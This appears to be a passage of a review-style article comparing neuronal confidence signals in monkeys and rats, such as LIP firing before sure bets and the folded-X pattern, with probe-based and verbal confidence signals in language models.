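# Confidence neurons in primate brains as a standard for judging uncertainty signals in language models

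## What a confidence signal is and how animals and models are tested for one

In the study of decisions, confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that a choice it has made is correct. Unlike people, rats and monkeys cannot report their confidence in words, but since 2008 neuroscientists have recorded neurons in both whose firing tracks how likely the animal's latest choice is to be right, before the animal has found out. More recently, researchers have found that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also compute numbers while working on an answer that predict, better than chance, whether it will be right.

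Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave trivia questions to six openly available models and read each model's internal state after the question but before the first word of the answer. From that state they computed one number per question. Between a question that the model went on to answer correctly and one that it got wrong, the number was higher for the correct one 73 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. Written as a fraction, this figure is the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The number did little better than guessing on grade-school mathematics problems. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran a similar test on programming tasks. A single internal state, read before the model wrote any code, predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the code would pass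 its tests.

A language model's internal state predicts whether its answer is right, and the activity of some neurons in a monkey does the same for the monkey's answer. It is unclear whether this similarity makes the model's signal metacognitive. A metacognitive state is one that monitors or evaluates the system's own cognition, and how much that requires is disputed.

Predicting a model's mistakes from its internal state does not by itself show that the state carries a confidence signal, because the difficulty of the questions can also predict mistakes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on only the text of the question, and on trivia it outperformed the classifier that read the model's internal state for five of the six models. The internal classifier did better on questions about cities and birth years, a kind neither classifier had been fitted to. In Di Cicco's data,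 prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, though the internal state still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was subtracted. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, its internal states add little to predictions across questions once the baseline includes each question's difficulty. These states still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which is harder to attribute to difficulty because it is the same for both answers.

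Strictly defined, confidence concerns a choice already made, so a reading taken before the model has answered is a forecast.

### A choice and a judgment of the choice

*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) uses the example of a cyclist on a winding country lane. At each bend, the cyclist uses the curve of the road and the apparent movement of the trees to decide whether to turn the handlebars left or right. If the brain adds these cues into one quantity, positive for left and negative for right, that quantity is the decision variable, and its sign determines which way the cyclist turns. When it starts to rain, the cyclist steers by the same procedure but is less sure that each turn is right, and may even sense, just after moving the handlebars, that the last turn was a mistake.

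Two different things can make the cyclist unsure. The road may bend so slightly that it hardly favors either direction, which is low stimulus strength. Or the bend may be sharp and the rain may hide it, which is low reliability. Experimenters usually vary stimulus strength, because they can set it exactly. They write it as Δ, and they suppose that the brain works with a noisy copy of it,

d = Δ + ε,

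where ε is the noise and d the decision variable. When d is far from zero, noise alone is unlikely to have carried it to the wrong side, so the choice is probably right. When d is close to zero, the choice could easily have gone the other way. An observer with a good grasp of the noise could therefore convert the size of d into a probability of being correct. This probability belongs to a single decision. Accuracy is a different quantity, the share of correct choices over many decisions, and an animal can be 80 percent accurate on a given stimulus while being nearly certain on one trial and close to indifferent on the next.

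A first-order signal is about the question being decided, like the cues about the road and d itself in the example. A second-order signal evaluates the decision and can conflict with the first-order signal behind it, as when the cyclist senses a mistake. If there are two options, the chooser has no bias, and confidence only measures how far d lies from zero, then confidence can fall to 50 percent but no lower. Anything that tipped d toward the other option would have changed the choice. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a language model can detect its own errors after committing to an answer if it has second-order confidence, but not if its confidence is purely first-order.

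Yeung and Summerfield's review describes a loophole in that test. Evidence still being processed when the cyclist moves can keep changing d, so a later reading of d may contradict the choice even if the brain has no separate evaluator. A detected error therefore shows that the judgment drew on more than the value d had at the moment of choice, but it does not show that a separate process was involved.

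In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish between the sensitivity and calibration of confidence. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 75 percent confidence are right 75 percent of the time. In their example, the confidence of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had a respectable AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was consistently too high. Sensitivity matters more when judging whether a signal evaluates a decision, because a badly calibrated signal may need only a change of scale, but rescaling can't help a signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

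### How an animal reveals its confidence

Animals can't say how confident they are, so researchers have to infer it from what they give up or risk. Sanders's 2013 dissertation on confidence in people and rodents, *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence*, reviews the available tasks and their weaknesses.

The oldest design lets the animal opt out. The animal can sort a stimulus into one of two categories or choose a third response that earns a small but certain reward. Monkeys, dolphins and pigeons have all done versions of this task. However, an animal can learn to use the third response without estimating anything about itself. Trying to sort hard stimuli earns less on average than the safe response, so ordinary reward learning will teach the animal to choose the safe response for those stimuli. In effect, the animal learns "difficult" as a third category. One research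 group tried to prevent this by rewarding animals only at the end of a block of trials, but Sanders points out that a more sophisticated learning rule could still link the reward to the responses that earned it.

A better version of the test includes trials with no safe option. If the animal simply chose the safe option for difficult stimuli, its accuracy on a given stimulus should be the same whether it declined that option or was never offered it. Monkeys and rats are more accurate when they have declined it, but pigeons in the studies that Sanders cites are not. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, by Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen, describes the best-known case. A monkey watches a patch of moving dots and decides whether they drift left or right. On a random half of the trials, well after the dots have vanished, a "sure bet" target appears that guarantees a smaller reward. The monkey cannot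 tell in advance whether the sure bet will appear, so it has to judge the motion every time. It was more accurate when it declined the sure bet than when the bet was not offered, within each level of difficulty and even for repeats of the identical dot pattern. This result rules out the explanation that the monkey simply avoids hard stimuli, but not, by itself, another that Sanders raises, that an animal takes the safe option when it notices it was not paying attention.

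In a second kind of task, the animal chooses first and then bets on its choice. Monkeys have learned to place high and low bets this way, but the payoffs must be chosen carefully, as a human case shows. A patient known as GY had damage to the primary visual cortex and could detect patterns in the blind part of his visual field that he said he did not see. He was right 70 percent of the time there, yet on his correct trials he bet high 67 times and low 74 times, as if at random. In his normal field he bet high on 24 of 25 correct trials. With those stakes, anyone who does better than chance earns most by always betting high. His seemingly random bets could therefore reflect a poor betting strategy or a dislike of losing money as easily as the lack of a confidence signal for the blind field.

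The third kind of test measures how long the animal will wait for a reward. After the animal makes its choice, the reward for a correct choice comes after an unpredictable delay, and the animal can give up at any moment and start a new trial. The surer it is, the longer it should be willing to wait. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes a version for monkeys, which had to keep pressing the picture they had chosen for between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds to get water. Because the reward normally ends the wait on a correct trial, the experimenters withheld the water on about a fifth of correct trials until the monkey let go, to see how long it would hold on. Waiting time gives a graded measure of confidence, whereas a safe option gives only yes or no. Sanders notes that waiting time also depends on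 what the animal has learned about the delays, how much it minds losing time, and how well it judges time. When people did the waiting task, though, their waiting times correlated strongly with the confidence they then stated.

A bet, a wait or a safe option that follows the decision is often called a "post-decision wager", but whether the animal reports a choice on every trial matters more than the label. When a monkey takes the sure bet instead of reporting a direction, nobody can tell whether it would have been right, so the trials on which it was least sure have no choice to score. Fetsch and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their task, and later experiments in people and monkeys removed it. When a task records both a choice and a confidence report on every trial, researchers can hold the stimulus fixed and compare confidence on right and wrong choices, including on low-confidence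 trials. They also need both reports to detect disagreement between a choice and the animal's evaluation of it.

The sure-bet recordings come from monkeys, in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. But most single-neuron work on confidence in orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area above the eyes that neuroscientists link to predicting the value of outcomes, used rats. In the founding study, from 2008, rats told odors apart, and some orbitofrontal neurons fired differently for correct choices and errors before any reward arrived, even at equal difficulty. A standard based on "primate" confidence neurons therefore relies on rat data for one of its main parts, and whether monkey orbitofrontal neurons behave the same way is a separate empirical question.

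### The same measurements in a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. The small model in Di Cicco's experiment has 36 layers, each producing 2,560 numbers per token. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is to come next.

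When a question has two possible answers, A and B, the answer-logit difference is the gap between their logits. Its sign shows which answer the model favors, and its size shows how strongly. It is the natural candidate for a decision variable, and Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) test it as one in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They first caution that a large gap could predict correctness for either of two reasons. It may come from an orderly weighing of the relevant evidence, from which one could in principle compute the probability of being right. Or it may be a rough preference score that is swayed by irrelevant features but happens to correlate with accuracy. The same caution applies to every signal discussed so far.

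Researchers read other quantities out of the activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples. *No Answer Needed* uses a very simple one, made by subtracting the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right. The result is a direction, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it.

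Activation steering tests whether a model uses a confidence signal. The experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its behavior changes, roughly as a physiologist passes current through an electrode. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took 25 trials on which the model was highly confident and 25 on which it was not, and subtracted the average low-confidence activations from the average high-confidence ones. Because the model answered correctly on all 50 trials, the difference should reflect confidence more than success. They scaled the difference to 3 percent of the normal size of the activations at each layer, then added it, or its reverse, at a range of strengths. Both methods need access to a model's internals, so they run on open models such as Google's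 Gemma 3 27B and not on the strongest commercial systems.

A model can also be asked to state its confidence, as a percentage or as a category such as "almost certain". This is called verbal confidence. It provides a choice and a confidence report on the same question, which took animal researchers some effort to achieve. But a model's training text contains many examples of people saying how sure they are, so a stated 80 percent may copy how people talk about that sort of question. According to Steyvers and Peters, stated confidence also tends to separate right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence computed from token probabilities. In an extreme case from *No Answer Needed*, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.502 on trivia, while a probe on the same model's activations reached 0.804. Researchers can instead examine the post-answer activation, which is the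 model's internal state at the first token after the answer. Because the model processes text in order, this state cannot depend on later text, such as a request for a confidence rating.

In language models, the counterpart of opting out is abstaining. In the steering study, the model first answered 1,000 four-option questions, then saw them again with a fifth option for declining to answer. The first pass supplies a choice and a confidence for every question, including those on which the model later abstained. The monkey data have no choice for trials on which the animal opted out, and a monkey can't be returned to the state it was in before the offer. The incentives also differ. A monkey works for juice or water and loses some by being wrong, whereas the model is only told about the stakes and abstains because the prompt advises caution.

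### Why the comparison matters, and what to compare

Part of the interest in confidence signals comes from higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the system has a suitable representation of that state. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses such theories to derive indicators to look for in AI systems, including metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. A confidence signal is an obvious place to look for this monitoring, though finding one would at most raise the probability that the system is conscious.

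Five properties of the animal signals can serve as points of comparison. The first is the relation to evidence, meaning how confidence changes as the stimulus gets stronger and whether it still separates right from wrong choices when the stimulus stays the same. The second is separateness, meaning whether the signal is distinct from the decision variable or merely a reading of it. Fetsch and colleagues argue that the monkey's confidence arises from the same mechanism as its choice, yet they still count the sure bet as metacognition. Anyone who dismisses a model's signal because it is only a readout of its answer logits therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the monkey's signal.

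A confidence signal transfers if it serves many tasks, as a general sense of being right or wrong would, rather than just one. The trivia probe's failure on mathematics is an early sign that signals in language models may not transfer. A signal controls behavior if the system acts on it, by waiting, opting out or abstaining, and if changing the signal changes the action. The last property is the signal's role in learning. An animal that was sure and turns out to be wrong has more to learn from the outcome than one that was guessing, and its brain can adjust immediately. A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights, so an outcome can change what it does later in a conversation but not the network that produced the answer.

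## How parietal neurons carry a choice and its confidence together

Physiologists had an account of how LIP neurons take part in a choice before anyone looked for confidence there. Each neuron responds to one region of the visual scene, called its response field, and many LIP neurons keep firing while the monkey plans an eye movement into that region. In the moving-dots task, the monkey answers by looking at one of two targets. When one of these targets is in a neuron's response field, the neuron's firing rate rises while the monkey watches motion toward that target, and it rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. The neuron fires more slowly while the monkey watches motion toward the other target.

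### Accumulating evidence up to a bound

The usual explanation of the climb is that these neurons add up evidence. At a motion strength of 3.2 percent, only about three dots in a hundred move together from one moment to the next, while the rest jump to random places. A single glimpse is a poor guide to the direction, but adding many together gives a more reliable estimate. The running total, v, is positive for right and negative for left. It starts at zero, and each new sample pushes it up or down. On average it drifts toward the correct side at a speed proportional to the motion strength, but on any one trial it fluctuates and can end up on the wrong side. The decision ends when v reaches a fixed limit, called a bound, on either side. The bound it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there largely determines the reaction time. If the dots vanish before v reaches a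 bound, the sign of v determines the choice.

This running total is a decision variable that grows over time. A higher bound makes decisions slower and more accurate, so one mechanism can account for both speed and accuracy. In a common variant, each direction has its own total, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice. Evidence for left counts mostly against right, so one total tends to fall as the other rises.

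For a long time, the support for this account came from firing averaged over many trials, but averaging removes the wandering that is supposed to explain errors. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and observed this wandering in single decisions. Traces from different trials spread apart over time, as running totals of noisy samples should, and a decoder using these neurons' activity predicted the choice about as well as one using a simulated accumulator. However, Seideman, Stanford and Salinas (2022), in *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP*, tested the account in two monkeys under time pressure and argued that it conflicts with the neurons' role in selecting where to look.

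### Intermediate firing before a sure bet

If LIP neurons hold the running total, their firing should also show how close the decision was. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested this with the sure-bet task in two monkeys, recording 70 LIP neurons one at a time. The dots stayed on for 100 to 900 milliseconds, and the monkey could answer only after a further delay of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. On trials with a sure target, the target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Choosing it earned about 80 percent of the reward for a correct answer, while a wrong answer earned nothing and led to a short timeout. The monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief.

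In the fifth of a second before the sure target appeared, when the monkey did not yet know whether it would get the offer, firing was high if the monkey later chose the target in the neuron's response field, low if it chose the opposite target, and in between if it took the sure target. Compared with trials on which the monkey chose a direction, firing on sure-target trials was lower by about 20 percent of the neuron's pre-motion firing rate when the dots moved toward the target in its response field, and higher by about 18 percent of that rate when they moved away.

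The intermediate average on sure-target trials could also have come from a mixture of trials on which the neurons were fully committed to one side or the other, if the monkey took the sure target for some unrelated reason. Such a mixture would have a large spread. Kiani and Shadlen compared the variance of firing on sure-target trials with the variance of a pool of trials on which the monkey had chosen one direction or the other. The sure-target trials varied significantly less, so firing must have been intermediate on many of them. On single trials, too, the further a neuron's firing was from its middle level, the less likely the monkey was to take the sure target. The effect of any one neuron was small, as expected if a large population controls the behavior.

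### What is left for an associative explanation

According to an associative explanation, reward has simply taught the animal to choose the safe response when a particular cue is present. The controls in this experiment rule out the candidate cues one at a time.

The monkeys were more accurate when they declined the offer, at almost every motion strength and duration. This rules out the simplest cue they could have used, the difficulty set by the experimenter.

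The random dots could also give the monkey a subtler cue, because two patches of the same nominal strength can contain different amounts of motion. A monkey could learn to opt out when the motion was visibly weaker. In 114 of the 200 sessions, half the trials at each motion strength therefore replayed an identical sequence of dots. The advantage persisted on these trials, so the difference between good and bad trials came from within the monkey.

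Difficulty affects both neural firing and the monkey's betting, so the two could correlate even with no direct link between them. To control for this, Kiani and Shadlen subtracted from each trial's response the average response to motion of the same strength and direction. The remaining random fluctuations still predicted when the monkey would take the sure target, even on trials with replayed dots.

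Kiani and Shadlen also tested whether the monkey treated "unsure" as a third answer that competed with left and right from the start. They recorded another 19 neurons whose response fields contained the place where the sure target would appear. That place never changed during the experiment, so the monkey could have planned to look there while the dots were still moving. Before the sure target appeared, however, these neurons were only weakly active and their firing did not predict the bet. The result also counts against the idea that the monkey simply shifted its attention to the sure target's location on hard trials.

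These controls don't rule out one associative explanation, which Kiani and Shadlen endorse. The monkey may have learned that the sure target is the better choice when activity in its own decision circuit is at an intermediate level. In their view, this removes "the need to resort to metacognitive explanations". Fetsch and colleagues, including Kiani and Shadlen, later counted the same behavior as metacognition, so the disagreement seems to be more about the word than the mechanism. Further controls of this kind couldn't settle the question, because every report of confidence depends on some internal state, and an animal could always have learned through reward what to do in that state. But the monkey's cue is internal and tracks accuracy, which distinguishes the monkey from an animal that has only learned which pictures are hard.

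### From a running total to the odds of being right

To turn v into confidence, Kiani and Shadlen compute how much more likely one direction is than the other, given the total v and the time t at which accumulation stopped:

log [ P(right | v, t) / P(left | v, t) ] = log [ Σᵢ p(v, t | right, Cᵢ) P(Cᵢ) / Σᵢ p(v, t | left, Cᵢ) P(Cᵢ) ]

Here Cᵢ is one of the motion strengths in the experiment and P(Cᵢ) is how often it occurs. The monkey does not know how strong the motion was on a given trial, so the sums average over the possible strengths. A further term for the prior odds of right and left is zero, since both were equally common.

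Time affects the log odds only because of that averaging. If every trial had the same motion strength, the log odds would be proportional to v alone. With a mixture of strengths, a total that built up slowly suggests weak motion, and under weak motion noise could more easily have produced the same total from the wrong direction. Suppose that strong motion pushes v by 1 per second and weak motion by 0.1, that noise adds a variance of 1 per second, and that the two strengths are equally common. If we ignore the bound, a total of 1 after one second gives a 71 percent chance of being right. The same total after nine seconds gives 56 percent, because strong motion would almost certainly have pushed v further by then.

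In the model, the monkey takes the sure target whenever the log odds in favor of its choice fall below a criterion. The model has three free parameters, which set how strongly motion pushes v, how high the bound is, and where the criterion lies. Kiani and Shadlen fitted them to how often the monkeys took the sure target and how accurate they were when it wasn't offered. Without further fitting, the model then predicted how accurate the monkeys would be after declining the sure target, and it accounted for 95 percent of the variation. This is good evidence that a quantity like the log odds governed the bets. It doesn't show that LIP neurons compute the log odds, since their firing matched the model's v only approximately, and some other circuit could combine v with elapsed time.

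### A winner that always finishes at the same height

The experimenters in that study decided how long the dots stayed on. When the monkey may instead answer as soon as it is ready, the winning total in a race is always at its bound when the decision ends, whether the decision was easy or hard, so it can't indicate confidence on its own. According to the balance-of-evidence hypothesis, which Vickers proposed in 1979, confidence depends on the difference between the winning and losing totals. Since the winning total always ends at the same height, all the information about confidence must come from the losing total. If the losing total is far behind, the choice is probably right.

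Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, checked this prediction in the recordings of Steinemann and colleagues, which come from eight sessions with two monkeys and contain between 54 and 203 neurons per session. They used the neurons whose response fields covered the left target, which were on the winning side when the monkey chose left and on the losing side when it chose right. A weighted sum of these neurons' spikes in a tenth of a second shortly before the eye movement predicted whether the choice was correct. Its AUROC was 0.72 for left choices and lower for right choices, contrary to the hypothesis that the losing side would be more informative. Neurons on the losing side fire less, so their spike counts may be a noisier source. But the hypothesis also predicted that the winning side would carry almost no information about whether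 the choice was correct, and it carried a good deal.

This is because only the average firing of the winning neurons ends at a fixed level. Some fire more before quick answers to strong motion, others fire more the longer the decision has taken, and these tendencies cancel out in the average. The mean firing of each of these two groups on a trial, used together, predicted accuracy as well as all the neurons did. Zylberberg and Shadlen don't consider the groups separate cell types, because the neurons' properties vary continuously. Eye position could have been a trivial explanation for the result, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.57.

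The decoded signal rose with motion strength on both correct choices and errors, which is called a double-increase pattern. Some researchers instead treat a folded-X pattern, in which confidence falls on errors as the stimulus gets stronger, as the mark of a confidence signal. The double-increase pattern did match the confidence reports of people who indicated a direction and their confidence with a single hand movement. Like those reports, the decoded signal was higher for correct choices than for errors and lower after slow decisions. The rise on errors could also result from training the decoder to predict accuracy. Strong motion usually leads to correct choices, so such a decoder will give a high score to any trial on which the neurons reflect strong motion, including the rare ones that the monkey gets wrong. The 0.72 pools easy and hard trials, so difficulty contributes to it, as it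 does to the scores of probes in language models.

In an older set of recordings, one direction was correct on 80 percent of trials, and the decoded signal was also higher when the monkey chose that direction. A sensible estimate of the chance of being correct should show this difference, but a measure of motion strength alone would not.

The monkeys in these experiments never reported their confidence by betting, waiting or opting out, so it is unknown whether the decoded number matched their confidence or whether any other part of the brain used it. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge this but also see an advantage in it, because a signal in animals that never learned to report confidence cannot be a by-product of planning the report. The data also cannot separate confidence in a correct choice from expectation of the reward that follows it.

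### A choice and a bet in one eye movement

In *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2025) had monkeys report both their choice and their confidence on every trial by looking at one of four targets. Looking left or right reported the direction of motion, and each side had a high-bet target and a low-bet target. A correct high bet earned more juice than a correct low bet, a wrong high bet led to a timeout of two to three seconds, and a wrong low bet had no penalty. The 2024 preprint of the study, *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*, describes 407 LIP neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys were more accurate when they bet high, even on repeats of the same dots. Their accuracy after low bets was still well above chance, so these bets were real answers made with little confidence.

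The study's main question was whether the choice and the confidence in it form one after the other or at the same time. In a serial model, one accumulator reaches its bound and fixes the choice, and evidence accumulated afterwards decides between a high and a low bet. In a parallel model, two accumulators race over the same stretch of evidence. The winner fixes the choice, and the loser's total and the elapsed time together give the odds of being right, much as in the balance-of-evidence hypothesis. The parallel model fitted better in both monkeys on a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better (about 824,000 against 879,000 in one monkey and 1.21 million against 1.30 million in the other).

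Error trials distinguished the models most clearly. In the serial model, evidence that arrives after a wrong choice tends to reveal the mistake, especially when the motion is strong, so high bets on errors should become rarer as the motion strengthens. In the monkeys, they became more common. For this comparison, Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch had fitted both models only to correct trials, so the error trials tested the models on data they had not been fitted to. The result fits the idea that the double increase, in which confidence rises with motion strength on both correct and error trials, appears when an animal has to report its choice and confidence simultaneously, with no time to revise. They did not test a mixed model, with parallel accumulation followed by some extra processing, and the result does not exclude one.

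The neurons' firing showed the same timing. It began to predict both the choice of direction and the bet about 200 milliseconds after the motion started. Decoders for the choice and the bet rose above chance together, and while the monkey was deliberating, the strength of the choice signal best matched the bet signal when there was no lag between them.

The design's weak point is that the monkey bets by looking at a particular place on the screen. LIP neurons help plan eye movements, so a neuron that fires before high bets may only be preparing a look at the high target. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch reply that the firing has the statistical signature of accumulating evidence, which simple motor preparation should lack. This shows that the eye-movement plan forms from evidence, but not that the confidence signal would exist without the plan. The monkeys that never bet help address this, because their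 LIP neurons carried information about accuracy even with no bet to prepare.

The two studies still disagree about where the information is. The parallel model takes it from the loser, whereas Zylberberg and Shadlen found more of it in the winner. But a model of behavior shows only which quantities would be enough to produce the bets. The brain may get equivalent quantities elsewhere, such as from winning neurons that reflect motion strength and elapsed time. It is also unclear whether any of this activity drives the behavior. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch count at least four studies that disturbed LIP and support a causal role for it in visual decisions, and one that inactivated LIP and found no effect.

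### Is it a second-order signal?

Confidence in Kiani and Shadlen's model depends only on the distance of v from zero, adjusted for time, so it cannot conflict with the choice as a second-order signal can. By this criterion, the best-known confidence signal in the primate brain is read from a first-order variable.

The later recordings complicate this but don't refute it. In Zylberberg and Shadlen's data, the weights that best predict the choice are very different from those that best predict its accuracy. Their similarity was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and the choice signal alone predicted accuracy with an AUROC of only 0.57. Confidence in LIP therefore reflects more than the strength of the choice signal. But the extra information is about motion strength and decision time, which are facts about the process that produced the choice. Information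 about accuracy also appeared at nearly the same time as information about the choice. The separate direction makes it easy for other brain areas to read out confidence separately, but it is weaker evidence for a separate evaluator.

In the betting task, the same neurons tended to contribute to decoding both the choice and the bet. The correlation between their weights in the two decoders was modest, about 0.2 in each monkey, but there was no sign of two distinct groups of neurons. Two findings suggest that the monkey may also evaluate its choice after making it. The bet signal peaked about a tenth of a second after the eye movement, later than the choice signal. On a few trials, the monkey quickly made a second eye movement that reversed its choice, its bet or both, and changes from wrong to right were more common when the motion was strong. However, evidence still being processed at the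 first eye movement could produce such corrections without a second process.

*Evidence or Confidence* proposes the opposite, that the rising activity in LIP might itself represent confidence. In an experiment with either two or four possible answers, LIP neurons fired less before the motion began when there were four. A total of raw evidence should start from zero in both cases, while the chance of being right starts at 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four. If the proposal is correct, the decision variable is a running estimate of confidence, and it makes little sense to ask which of them LIP neurons carry. The observation is suggestive, but displays with two and four targets differ in many ways besides confidence.

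Artificial networks help here because researchers can inspect everything inside them. In *Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system*, Wei and Wang (2015) used a simulated circuit of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory spiking neurons, which earlier work had used to model decisions about motion and which was not designed for confidence. Two groups of neurons, one for each direction, excite themselves and inhibit each other until one wins and keeps firing through the delay. Wei and Wang added a sure target as a third input and adjusted its strength over time to match the monkeys' behavior. The circuit then chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief, and was more accurate when it did not choose the sure target. Its neurons fired at intermediate rates before it chose the sure target.

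This network selects the sure target when the two groups are still firing at similar rates and neither has suppressed the other. Confidence, which Wei and Wang define as the probability of declining the sure target, is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two rates. Nothing in the circuit represents a probability or tracks time. Because the rates keep diverging during the delay, the monkey should choose the sure target less often if it appears later, while accuracy should hardly change. In Kiani and Shadlen's model, the timing of the offer should make little difference because v stays fixed after accumulation stops.

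Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained networks for confidence. In one version, the network judged the orientation of a pattern and could opt out for a small guaranteed reward. In 97 of 100 trained networks, the units most closely tied to the decision behaved like LIP neurons, with intermediate activity before the network opted out. In a related version that learned to classify digits and to predict whether its answer was correct, two dimensions captured over 97 percent of the variation in the last internal layer. The first gave the decision. The second gave the confidence and was close to the absolute value of the first, even though the network had a separate output for confidence and units that mainly predicted it.

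The results of Webb and colleagues are also relevant to the main rival of the balance-of-evidence hypothesis, which holds that confidence ignores the evidence against a choice and so must rest on a different variable from the choice itself. Many researchers concluded this because people and animals tend to be more confident when the evidence for their choice is strong, even if the evidence against it is proportionally stronger too and they are no more accurate. The networks developed the same bias, although their decisions and confidence shared one variable. The bias grew about fivefold when only contrast varied in the training images, and it reversed when only noise varied. Relying on contrast was reasonable for a network trained on images in which contrast predicted accuracy, and it distorted confidence only on test images in which contrast did not.

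In the same networks, a single variable can easily look like two. When Webb and colleagues added noise to the last internal layer, the noise reduced confidence's ability to separate right from wrong answers more than it reduced the accuracy of decisions. When they nearly silenced the first layer to imitate damage to the visual cortex, the network still classified images well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. Damage could therefore produce GY's pattern of good guesses and uninformative bets even without a separate confidence system.

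The LIP recordings set a lower standard for language models than the phrase "confidence neurons" suggests. If the difference between a model's answer logits is closer to zero on questions it declines than on those it answers, that would be a fair counterpart to the intermediate firing before a sure bet. The comparison would be stronger if random variation in this difference, across repeats of the same question, also predicted when the model declined.

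## Why confidence should rise on correct trials and fall on errors

The confidence signal decoded from LIP rose with motion strength on errors as well as on correct choices, so it would fail a widely used statistical test for confidence signals. The test requires a folded-X pattern, in which the graphed line for correct choices rises and the line for errors falls from the same starting point, like the right half of an X. According to Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, neuroscientists have used this pattern to identify confidence signals in rat orbitofrontal cortex, in the pulvinar (a part of the thalamus) and in the size of the human pupil.

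As questions get easier, confidence should rise on correct trials, which is unsurprising. It should also fall on errors, which is less intuitive because it means that someone who gets an easy question wrong should be less sure of the answer than someone who gets a hard question wrong.

### Errors on easy stimuli are close calls

In the model from the cyclist example, d = Δ + ε, we assume that the noise ε follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. We also assume that the positive answer is correct and call the stimulus strength m, so d varies around m from trial to trial. The observer chooses by the sign of d and judges confidence by its size, |d|.

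An error then occurs only if the noise is more negative than −m. At a strength of 2, this happens on about 2 percent of trials. Noise that large is rare and noise much larger is rarer still, so most of the draws that get past −2 get only slightly past it. Their average is −2.37, which leaves d at −0.37, barely on the wrong side of zero. A correct choice needs no such accident, and the average d on correct trials moves up with m. In symbols,

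mean |d| on correct trials = m + φ(m) / Φ(m)

mean |d| on error trials = φ(m) / Φ(−m) − m

where φ(m) is the height of the bell curve at m and Φ(m) is the share of the curve that lies below m, which is also the share of correct choices.

| Stimulus strength | Share correct | Mean size of d on correct trials | Mean size of d on error trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
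| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

If the observer converts |d| in the same way on every trial into a probability of being correct, that probability will show the same pattern.

Even when the strength stays the same, choices with a larger |d| are more likely to be correct. At a strength of 1, choices are correct 96 percent of the time when |d| is above 1 and 72 percent of the time otherwise. The monkeys' greater accuracy after declining the sure bet, even on replayed dots, is an example of this effect.

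Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, prove the folded-X pattern without assuming a bell curve. They define confidence as the posterior probability that the choice is correct, given the decision variable d. Their proof requires two conditions. First, the conversion from d to confidence doesn't depend on stimulus strength. Second, as the stimulus gets stronger, values of d that imply high confidence become steadily more common among correct choices and rarer among errors. The second condition is close to the conclusion itself, so most of the later dispute concerns the first.

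The bell-curve example also assumes that noise in d causes every error. Suppose instead that the observer's hand slips on 2 percent of trials and gives the opposite answer to the one d favors, while confidence still comes from |d|. Average confidence on errors becomes about 0.80, 0.60 and 1.16 at the three strengths, so it rises at the highest strength instead of continuing to fall. Ordinary errors are so rare at a strength of 2 that slips make up nearly half of all errors, and d is large on most slips. An observer who noticed a slip would report very low confidence, but noticing it requires comparing the action with d. A few careless responses can therefore hide the expected pattern even in an animal whose confidence signal fits the theory.

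### Where 0.75 comes from

The theory also predicts an average confidence of 0.75 for a stimulus that favors neither answer, even though accuracy on such a stimulus is 50 percent.

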